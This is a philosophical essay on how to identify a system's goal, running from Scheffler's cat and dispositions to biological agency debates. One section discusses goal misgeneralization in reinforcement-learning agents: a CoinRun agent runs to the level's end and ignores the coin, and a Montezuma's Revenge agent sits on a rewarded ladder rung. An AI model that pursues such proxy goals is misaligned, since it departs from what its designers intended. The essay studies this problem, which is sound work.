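An account of goal-directedness still has to pick out a single goal and allow for goals that a system never reaches. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised both requirements as objections to Braithwaite's account in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), using the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges.

### The cat at the empty hole

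Braithwaite defined goal-directed behaviour by the conditions under which it reaches its end. If a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, no chain of events leads from the crouching to a caught mouse, so on this definition the cat has no goal. Tugby adds the case of scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. Appealing to feedback does not solve the problem, because a mouse that isn't there sends no signals to correct the cat's behaviour.

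Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the behaviour succeed, but Scheffler's second problem then arises. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but it would crouch in the same way if it were waiting for a bird. It would also go for a bowl of cream if someone put one within reach. Tugby stresses that the difficulty is more than ignorance, because if having a goal consists only in a pattern of behaviour, and several goals share the same pattern, there is no fact about which of them the cat has.

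A machine can fail every time even when its target exists. The light-seeking machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined overshoots by more at each turn, like the torpedo in the section on feedback, and misses, so a record of where it ends up would never include the light.

The rule that governs the torpedo's turns is more informative. The torpedo turns towards the ship every time, but too far. If it pointed exactly at the ship, it would not turn. The ship's direction is therefore an unstable fixed point of the rule, and an observer can use it to identify the target without seeing a hit. A torpedo with its wires reversed has the same fixed point but turns away from the ship. This method requires a target that the sensor can detect, so it does not help with the cat.

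### What the cat would do

The natural repair is to define the goal by what the system would do if conditions changed. The cat is trying to catch a mouse if it would catch one that appeared, chasing it if necessary. Sommerhoff had already defined directive correlation by what would happen under other conditions, and Woodfield discussed a similar repair to Braithwaite's account in 1976. The definition still does not mention goals or intentions.

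Tugby argues that this repair fails in the same ways as attempts to define dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that we describe by what a thing would do. The simplest definition of "fragile" is "would break if struck". In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin attacked such definitions with the example of a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then forget the mouse.

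David Lewis amended the definition of dispositions in 1997 by requiring the thing to keep the relevant inner property during the test. For the cat, this means assuming that its state of mind stays the same when the mouse appears. The amendment handles the salmon, but two other kinds of counterexample remain:

- Something outside the thing may block the effect. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it without changing the uranium. Tugby's parallel is a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly misses because its prey casts confusing shadows.
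- Something outside may produce the effect without the disposition. Lewis imagined a foam dish that is not fragile but makes such an annoying noise when struck that someone nearby tears it apart. Likewise, a bird that always wounds its prey without killing it behaves as if wounding were its goal.

The bird is a weaker counterexample than the live wire. A bird trying only to wound its prey should stop once the prey is hurt, whereas one trying to kill should attack again. Scheffler's cream example is also less of a problem if one asks what would have changed the cat's crouching, instead of what the cat would do next. An experienced cat would eventually stop waiting at the hole if mice stopped using it, but not because the household had run out of cream. The cat might still be waiting for anything small that moves, rather than for mice in particular.

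Any such definition also has to exclude interference, which risks making it trivial. Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles are present, but nobody can list all possible obstacles. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. That is equally true of a cushion, so the definition would not distinguish the cat from things that lack the goal.

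Another of Scheffler's examples is a dog pawing at the door of a cave. Tugby supposes that it is freezing outside, so if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and stay in. One could add "provided its goal does not change", but "goal" is the word being defined. "In ideal conditions" has the same fault, because which conditions are ideal depends on what the dog is trying to do. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a disposition need only show itself in a suitable proportion of cases. A similar rule for goals would make the occasional offer of salmon harmless. It would not help with shadows that fall regularly, and someone would still have to choose which cases to count.

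Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition can work. His deeper objection is that if the dog would leave through an open door because it wants to get out, then the goal explains what the dog would do and cannot consist in it. Nagel could answer that the dog's nerves and muscles make it true that the dog would leave, just as the bonds in a glass make it true that the glass would break. This is reasonable, but the same nerves and muscles make countless other statements true, including the one about cream. Nagel would still need a way to pick out the statements that identify the goal.

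### Goals as powers

Tugby uses goal-directedness to explain what a system would do in other conditions, rather than the reverse. On his view, a power is a real property of a thing, directed at an effect that may never occur. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it always stays dry. He takes goal-directedness to be a power that shows plasticity and persistence. The cat still has the power to catch mice when an empty hole or a bowl of salmon prevents it from using that power.

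This explains how a goal can exist without success, but it creates a problem for anyone who wanted to do without purpose. Tugby adopts Kroll's theory that a disposition is a state directed at an end, and that nothing more basic explains the directedness. In this sense, even an electron's charge is directed at an end. Someone who hoped to remove ends from the description of embryos would therefore have to attribute them to grains of salt as well, and would still need plasticity and persistence to distinguish the two. Tugby reports that some critics find this basic directedness no easier to understand than dispositions themselves.

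Tugby holds that an unused power is directed at a type of event, such as dissolving in general, which exists as an abstract entity even if nothing ever dissolves. Many philosophers who believe in powers reject this Platonic view. The view allows for some impossible goals, such as accelerating a spaceship beyond the speed of light, because Tugby accepts types of event that the laws of nature forbid. But he doubts that there are types that logic forbids, so his account has trouble with at least one goal that people have had. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is mathematically impossible.

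The view does not solve the problem of many goals either. At any one time, a cat has the power to catch mice, the power to catch birds and the power to drink cream. Tugby distinguishes latent powers from active ones, so he could identify the cat's goal with the end of whichever power is active. But finding out which one is active requires the same evidence as before.

### Many utility functions for one policy

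Scheffler's second problem arises in mathematical form for artificial agents, because many utility functions can fit one policy. Some of these functions differ only in harmless ways, such as their units. The difference is more serious when functions rank the same actions best in every situation anyone has observed but different actions best elsewhere.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

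Let C be 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 if it does not, and let E be 1 if it reaches the end and 0 if it does not. In the training levels, C and E are always equal, so for any number w the function

U = wC + (1 − w)E

has the same value as C. With w = 1, only the coin matters, and with w = 0, only the end. With w = −3, the function is 4E − 3C, which penalises the agent for taking the coin, yet it also fits the training levels perfectly. Moving the coin makes the functions disagree. An agent that reaches the end without the coin then scores 0 on the first function, 1 on the second and 4 on the third.

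An agent that misses the coin might instead have no goal at all. To test this, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two hypotheses explained an agent's path through a small grid. One was that the agent was trying to reach some square, and the other was that it was a "device" following a fixed rule without pursuing a reward. When a policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training, the calculated probability that it was an agent was more than 99.9 per cent. When a policy got stuck after starting from a new place, the probability was about 7 per cent. Missing the intended goal can thus be evidence of a different one. However, the calculation considered only single squares as possible goals, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

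### Separating the candidates by experiment

Each change to the environment can eliminate the goals that predict the wrong behaviour. After moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level:

| Supposed goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
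| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Continues through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end | Continued through the wall all 114 times it got there |

The goal "move right" fits the agent's behaviour best, though perhaps not perfectly. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) put the rate for such an agent at 55.5 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for an agent trained in the usual way. The difference may be due to a slight attraction to the coin or to chance.

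In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the network learns, and an observer who knew only the reward could not have predicted it.

Training can also include situations where the goals require different behaviour. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training on levels where the coin's position varied only within the last fifth.

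*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) generalizes the problem by defining levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually gives the same results. An agent risks learning the proxy when these levels are rarer in training than in use. If they make up a share α of all levels, the chance that n random levels include none is (1 − α)ⁿ. When α is 2 per cent, this chance is 13 per cent for 100 levels and about 0.2 per cent for 300. Minimax regret training minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result, so a level where the agent runs past the coin matters even if it is rare.

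Unlike the cat's owner, experimenters can also restore a saved copy of an agent before every test, which lets them keep the inner property the same, as Lewis requires.

But no finite set of tests eliminates every rival. An agent might move right except when the sky is purple, and nobody will notice until a level has a purple sky. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could penalise complicated utility functions, which would favour "move right" over "move right unless the sky is purple". This is sensible, but the simpler description need not be the true one. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) addresses the related training problem of how many proxies, each a different partial measure of what the designers want, a learner must see before it does well on the rest. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the seen and unseen proxies are related.

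### Evidence from inside

The table leaves out another interpretation of the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. If so, the new position confuses the agent as shadows confuse the bird of prey, and the agent may run past the coin because it fails to detect it, even though it still has the goal of getting the coin.

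Internal evidence could help here where a record of the agent's movements cannot. If the network registered the coin's position and the agent still ran past it, failure to detect the coin would no longer be a plausible explanation. Langosco and colleagues instead examined the estimates of future reward made by the agent's "critic", which guided the learning of the "actor", the part that chose actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic may have failed to recognise the coin, or recognised it but given it no value, since its estimates would be the same in either case.

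The critic's estimate also did not match the actor's behavior. It was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted, in all 114 cases, that the agent would stop there.

This is a reason for caution about the proposal that an internal representation determines the goal when behaviour does not. The philosopher Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target. Tugby doubts that something so simple represents anything. Even if it does, a disconnected dial can point to 20 degrees while the room settles at 15. An internal state is evidence of a goal only if it helps to control what the system does, which can be tested by changing the state and watching the behaviour.

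Learned rewards can be misleading in another way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent trained on the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. To an observer, it could be an agent that wants the key and is stuck. But its reward during training came from a learned function that gave points for reaching the top rung, because that usually came before a real reward, and by that function staying there was a success. The function explains why the agent stayed there, but it does not prove that the rung is the agent's goal, since an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, as the CoinRun agent did.

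The best evidence of what Scheffler's cat is waiting for would be a brain state that keeps it at the hole and whose alteration makes it leave. A researcher would then have to find out what normally produces that state. If the smell of mice produces it and the sight of birds does not, a bird is no longer a serious candidate for the cat's goal. If any small moving animal produces it, "a mouse" is too specific a description of the goal.

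## Whether describing goals adds to describing mechanisms

A researcher who traced how a brain state keeps Scheffler's cat at the mousehole could explain every movement without saying that the cat is waiting for a mouse. Biologists disagree about whether the goal would still be worth mentioning. They disagree most about cells and embryos, which have no brain to hold a goal.

### Goals as hypotheses about control

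In *Mind Everywhere*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik (2026) argue that biologists need the concept of a goal even where they know the chemistry. Their framework builds on Levin's (2022) *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. They hold that a system has a goal whenever the concepts of control theory and behavioural science help someone to predict and control it. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. A thermostat has a little intelligence in this sense, and a lump of granite has none. One can influence a person with arguments and a dog with rewards, but a clock only by changing its parts. Levin and Resnik insist that finding where a tissue belongs on this spectrum requires experiments, not just observation.

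They accept that every goal-directed process has a physical mechanism. But they argue that knowing the molecules did not lead anyone to expect the surprising discoveries, even though anyone can give a molecular account of them afterwards. They propose judging a description by the research it leads to, which may take decades, and by how much control it gives relative to the effort required. In their favourite example of such control, a 24-hour treatment started 18 months of regrowth in a frog's leg.

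An example with invented numbers shows why this impresses an engineer. Specifying one of eight types for each of 1,000 cells takes 3,000 bits, while choosing one of four organs takes 2. If the short instruction works, the tissue must supply the remaining detail. But a small trigger can have a large and lasting effect in a system that doesn't represent the outcome, as a brief signal does in the two-valley model of a developing cell. Efficient control shows that the system can be moved to another attractor, and where an engineer can intervene to move it.

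### Faces that correct themselves

As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move to new positions. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, describes tadpoles whose facial organs began in the wrong places. The organs moved along unusual paths and over unusual distances, and still formed a largely normal frog face.

What a purely dynamical description would have predicted depends on the equation. Suppose an organ normally moves from position 0 to position 4, and an experimenter starts it at 1. If it moves a fixed distance, it ends at 5. If it follows

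dx/dt = k(4 − x)

it ends at 4. Both rules are dynamical and neither mentions a purpose. A biologist who had studied only normal tadpoles could not have chosen between them, whereas one who supposed that the face has a target would have bet on the second. The goal hypothesis earned its keep here by suggesting both the experiment and its result. It did not reveal what in the tadpole makes the speed depend on the distance left to go.

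A later study shows how reliable the bet is. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) used one of two drugs, thioridazine or ivermectin, to deform the faces of frog embryos, then moved the embryos to clean water. They measured the faces when the tadpoles began to feed and again around when the hind legs began to form, well before metamorphosis.

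| Feature | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the eye | Abnormal, then normal | Normal, then abnormal |
| Angle of the mouth | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Width of the two lower jaw cartilages | Too narrow, then closer to normal | Too narrow, then narrower |
| Angle of the ceratohyal, another facial cartilage | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |

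"Normal" in this table means the treated group no longer differed significantly from untreated tadpoles, which is weaker than showing that their faces were the same. The contrast is still clear. Biologists had assumed that tadpoles could begin to correct any facial defect unless a structure was missing, and the ivermectin group is a counterexample.

This result is consistent with Levin and Resnik's account, because they count a system as pursuing a goal whether or not it can reach it. They say a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries. But if a face that gets worse is compatible with the goal of a normal face, a face that recovers is only weak evidence for that goal. Until someone maps the basin, the attractor account does no better, because "outside the basin" only redescribes the failure. Neither account predicted which drug would do permanent damage.

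The clues to the difference are mechanistic. Jones and colleagues found that genes for two tissue-remodelling enzymes, and one for a hormone that regulates them, were slightly more active only in the tadpoles that were correcting their faces. The nerves also developed differently in the two groups. Yet Jones and colleagues had asked how a tadpole detects that its face is wrong, which is a question about a goal. That may be the wrong question, because an organ that follows the equation above doesn't detect anything.

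### Large cells, poisoned heads and trained genes

Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have unusually large cells, but their bodies and kidney tubules are normal in size. Fewer cells surround each tubule, and when the cells are huge, a single cell bends round to form the tube. In an invented example, a tubule 80 micrometres around needs eight cells 10 micrometres wide, five cells 16 micrometres wide, or one cell 80 micrometres wide.

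A model in which a tubule always has eight cells predicts that larger cells will form a larger tubule. A model in which some force or signal fixes the circumference predicts the right size, but can account for the single bent cell only if it also includes how cells change shape. The hypothesis that tubule size is the goal predicts the constant size directly, without specifying the mechanism. This example fits Levin and Resnik's definition of intelligence better than their other examples do. However, the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser had described such compensation by 1945, so nobody needed their framework to find it.

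Levin and Resnik's flatworms present a harder problem. Barium, which they call a completely novel challenge for the worm, blocks potassium from moving in and out of cells and makes the worm's head fall apart. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. If it had to pick 5 genes out of 20,000 by trial and error, it would face about 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so it cannot be searching blindly like Ashby's homeostat.

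A dynamical model fitted to healthy worms would probably have predicted only that the head would die. A model that included a general stress response might have done better, if disturbed potassium levels activate a small group of related genes whatever the cause. Such a response could work even if the worm's ancestors had never encountered barium. Saying that the worm solves a problem is consistent with both a guided search and an existing response that happens to work. Researchers could test between these explanations by exposing worms to poisons increasingly unlike anything their genes already respond to. Levin and Resnik also cite bioelectrical models of this adaptation, which Levin helped to develop, so descriptions of goals and mechanisms can be used together.

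The best argument for their approach comes from cases in which the equations are already known. They cite simulations of gene networks that show a form of Pavlovian conditioning: after a neutral stimulus has occurred together with an effective one, the neutral stimulus alone produces the response. The two-valley equation can illustrate how:

dx/dt = x − x³ + s

Suppose the effective stimulus and the neutral stimulus each add 0.25 to s. Neither alone reaches the 0.385 needed to move the system out of the valley near −1. Together they add 0.5 and, if they last long enough, move the system to the valley near 1, where it stays. If the neutral stimulus produces a response only when x is positive, it will now produce one by itself.

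The equation accounts for everything here, but someone could study it for years without thinking to present the stimuli together, which a psychologist would try right away. Vocabulary borrowed from behaviour can therefore lead to a discovery about a fully specified mechanism. This supports using psychologists' methods on cells more than it supports attributing goals to them, because the network learned without trying to achieve anything.

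### The case against biological agency

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) conclude that agency in biology is a concept without a research programme. They mainly criticise the view that all organisms direct themselves towards goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which selection explains, and the other depends on mental representations, which only some animals have. They see no third kind that yeast, ferns and mammals all share.

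To show that goals explain something selection does not, defenders of agency would have to find goals that differ from those selection has favoured. Selection can explain even behaviour that seems to work against reproduction. Some insects, for example, lay their eggs on car bonnets, which they apparently mistake for water, because they are attracted to a cue that used to indicate water reliably. Observers also cannot identify goals by asking what is good for the animal. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and soon die, while males kept away from females live longer. Observers can tell whether this behaviour is adaptive only by counting offspring.

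DiFrisco and Gawne also ask what a goal adds to an explanation of wound healing. Biologists explain healing by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Saying that the body has the goal of healing gives an experimenter nothing to change or measure, and it does not predict when healing will go wrong, as in a tumour. The claim that the organism as a whole controls its parts has the same problem, because an experimenter can alter a protein, a temperature or a voltage, but not the whole while leaving all the parts alone.

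Defenders often reply that large-scale conditions affect small-scale ones. DiFrisco and Gawne agree, but argue that mechanistic explanations can include such effects. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, and these channels change the voltage, but nobody calls the voltage an agent. They also explain cellular "decisions" mechanistically. When *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to lactose, it moves from one attractor to another, as some chemical mixtures do.

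They therefore suspect that agency is really a psychological idea. People readily see intentions in films of moving triangles. In one study, people who rejected purposive explanations of nature when they had time to think often accepted them when they had to answer within about three seconds. This bias towards seeing goals explains why the idea of agency is tempting, but it does not show that any particular goal is absent.

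Levin and Resnik openly call their approach mentalistic and ask that it be judged by its results, so the charge of disguise does not apply to them. They argue that brains evolved from cells that already used ion channels and electrical signals, so we should expect simpler forms of cognition outside brains. DiFrisco and Gawne answer this kind of argument with the evolution of flight. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree explains nothing. The comparison is fair within limits. Shared ancestry shows that cells contain some of the parts of a mind, but experiments are needed to show whether cells do any of the things minds do.

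In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball objects that the critics have mistaken a phenomenon for a rival theory. He compares agency to photosynthesis and the melting of ice, which are real although molecules fully explain them. He adds that selection explains why foxes chase hares but not which way a particular hare turns. That is true, but DiFrisco and Gawne attribute the turn to mechanisms in the hare, so the example does not expose a gap in their position. The comparison with photosynthesis is also premature, because biologists know what chemistry the photosynthesis of an oak and an alga has in common, whereas nobody has found what a virus hunting bacteria, one of Ball's examples, shares with a fox.

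However, the critics are too quick to equate goals with adaptation, because the accidentally assembled torpedo and some Lenia patterns recover from disturbances without any history of selection.

### Goals as shorthand

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) look for a position between fearing goal language and using it indiscriminately. They reject strong teleology, in which only a goal could explain what happens, as mysterious, but accept weak teleology, in which physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything.

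Even weak teleology applies only to suitable entities. To judge whether an entity is suitable, Bourrat and Barron propose imagining it moved to a random place in its normal environment and asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time.

| Entity | Put down at random in | What happens | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The nucleus | Generally nothing copies it | No |
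| Retrotransposon that encodes its own copying enzymes | The cell | It makes copies of itself in the genome | Yes |
| Organ | The body | It usually dies unless reconnected | No |
| Many kinds of cell | The body | They survive for a time and may divide | Yes, to some extent |
| Honeybee colony | The landscape | It goes on growing and reproducing | Yes |

By this test, the goal of a normal face belongs to the tadpole and not to its eye or jaw. A sea urchin cell that Driesch shook free does well on the test, since it can become a larva wherever it drifts. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary, and they consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. The test seems to measure independence more than the pursuit of goals. A worker bee does badly away from its colony, yet its flight home with nectar is a clearer example of goal-directed behaviour than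 most of what the colony does.

Bourrat and Barron distinguish whether an entity could have goals from whether it helps to describe it as having them. A heart fails the test for having goals, but "the heart is for pumping blood" usefully summarizes what would otherwise take a book on fluids, muscles and nerves to explain. Evolutionary biologists get good results by treating a gene as if it were trying to multiply. Such shorthand saves effort and suggests hypotheses.

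Goal explanations can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid the extent to which the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, explaining behaviour as being for the good of the species drew attention away from competition between individuals. Bourrat and Barron would keep a goal explanation only as long as it leads towards a more complete account of the mechanism. This fits the evidence from tadpoles and gene networks well, because in both cases the idea borrowed from behaviour suggested an experiment but did not provide the explanation.

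### If organisation does all the work

A purpose could be useful to biologists without being a cause. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the philosopher Fermín Fulda asks that an account of agency give it a place among causes and show that explanations cannot do without it. An argument that philosophers developed about the human mind is a problem for the first requirement. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in his brain is enough to make his legs move, there is nothing left for his desire to cause.

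Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, extend this to every account that identifies purpose with a kind of organisation. If the organisation is sufficient for the behaviour, the purpose can be deleted from the description without changing any prediction. They therefore require that a goal-directed behaviour be, in principle, "distinguishable by measurement from one without end-directedness", and that the difference not come from physical factors that already have a complete explanation. The autogen does not meet these requirements, because its chemistry determines each step whether or not anyone calls the closed shell a target.

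One answer is that a system's purpose is the same thing as its organisation. Temperature is a measure of molecular motion, so explaining a heated gas's expansion by the motion of its molecules does not show that temperature has no effect. A defender of Nagel's system-property view can say the same of goals. Froese and colleagues reply that an end differs from other constraints in that one can succeed or fail at it, and that on this view the difference has no effect. Nagel could accept this, because he never meant success and failure to be causes. The reply is more damaging to those who think that an organism's norms help to produce its behaviour.

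Levin and Resnik argue differently, citing work by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and others on large-scale states that seem to have more causal influence than the small-scale states composing them. For example, a system might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, and from D it stays at D. An experimenter who starts the system in each state equally often gains, on average, 0.81 bits of information about the starting state from seeing the next one. If the experimenter treats A, B and C as a single state and starts the system in each of the two resulting states equally often, the average gain rises to 1 bit.

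The rise comes from the choice of experiments. An experimenter who starts the system in D half the time, and in A, B and C a sixth of the time each, also gains 1 bit without grouping the states. The coarser description leads to more informative experiments but adds no cause. The example also doesn't involve goals, and weather maps offer the same advantage.

Froese and colleagues respond to their own argument by denying that the body fully determines what an organism does. Their irruption theory has three axioms: an agent's motivations make a difference to its body, nobody can measure how they do so, and the body's physical state only partly determines behaviour. According to *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, these axioms are close to the libertarian view of free will, on which free choices are not determined in advance. To an observer, the influence of a purpose would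 look like noise, which the body amplifies and its existing organisation turns into suitable behaviour.

The theory predicts that a body becomes less predictable when its behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, if striving made a nerve cell repeat its last state 80 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent, the uncertainty at each step would rise from about 0.29 bits to 0.72 bits. Froese and colleagues call their proposal speculative, and its physical consequences are not settled. An earlier draft, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, predicted that purpose speeds up entropy production, while the later version suggests that the added noise could slow an organism's use of energy.

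A deeper difficulty is that noise does not favour one outcome over another. The same burst of unpredictability would accompany a bacterium's approach to sugar and its escape from a poison, so the bacterium's existing organisation has to determine which occurs. That organisation is what made purpose superfluous in the original argument. Irruption theory lets the presence of a purpose make a difference, but it does not explain how the purpose's content could.

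### Results that would favour each side

Levin and Resnik and their critics could settle part of their dispute with a contest. Two teams would receive the same data on normal tadpoles and a few damaged ones. One would fit a dynamical model, and the other would assume a target face and use methods from the study of behaviour. Before seeing the results, both would predict how tadpoles respond to new kinds of damage, including which faces fail to recover. If the second team repeatedly predicted recoveries and failures that the first missed, or found an easier way to repair the ivermectin faces, that would favour Levin and Resnik. If the fitted model did at least as well for the same effort, DiFrisco and Gawne would have the better case. Bourrat and Barron would expect the teams to tie on accuracy, with less work for the team that assumed a target.

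If tadpoles' recovery is mainly an adaptation to particular injuries, they should recover best from those their ancestors often survived. Equally good recovery from unfamiliar injuries would show that a list of selected responses is a poor guide to how tadpoles recover, and that "restores a normal face" is a better one. Such recovery could still come from a mechanism as simple as Bertalanffy's vessel.

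Testing irruption theory requires comparing the same movement with and without a goal, which no contest of this kind does. For example, researchers could compare a leg that an animal moves to reach food with one that an experimenter's electrode moves in the same way. Extra unpredictability in the animal's own movement would be a start, but it could come from ordinary brain activity that the electrode bypasses. It would favour Froese and colleagues only if it remained as researchers measured more of the body's physical state. If it shrank with each new measurement, it would have come from unmeasured physiology.
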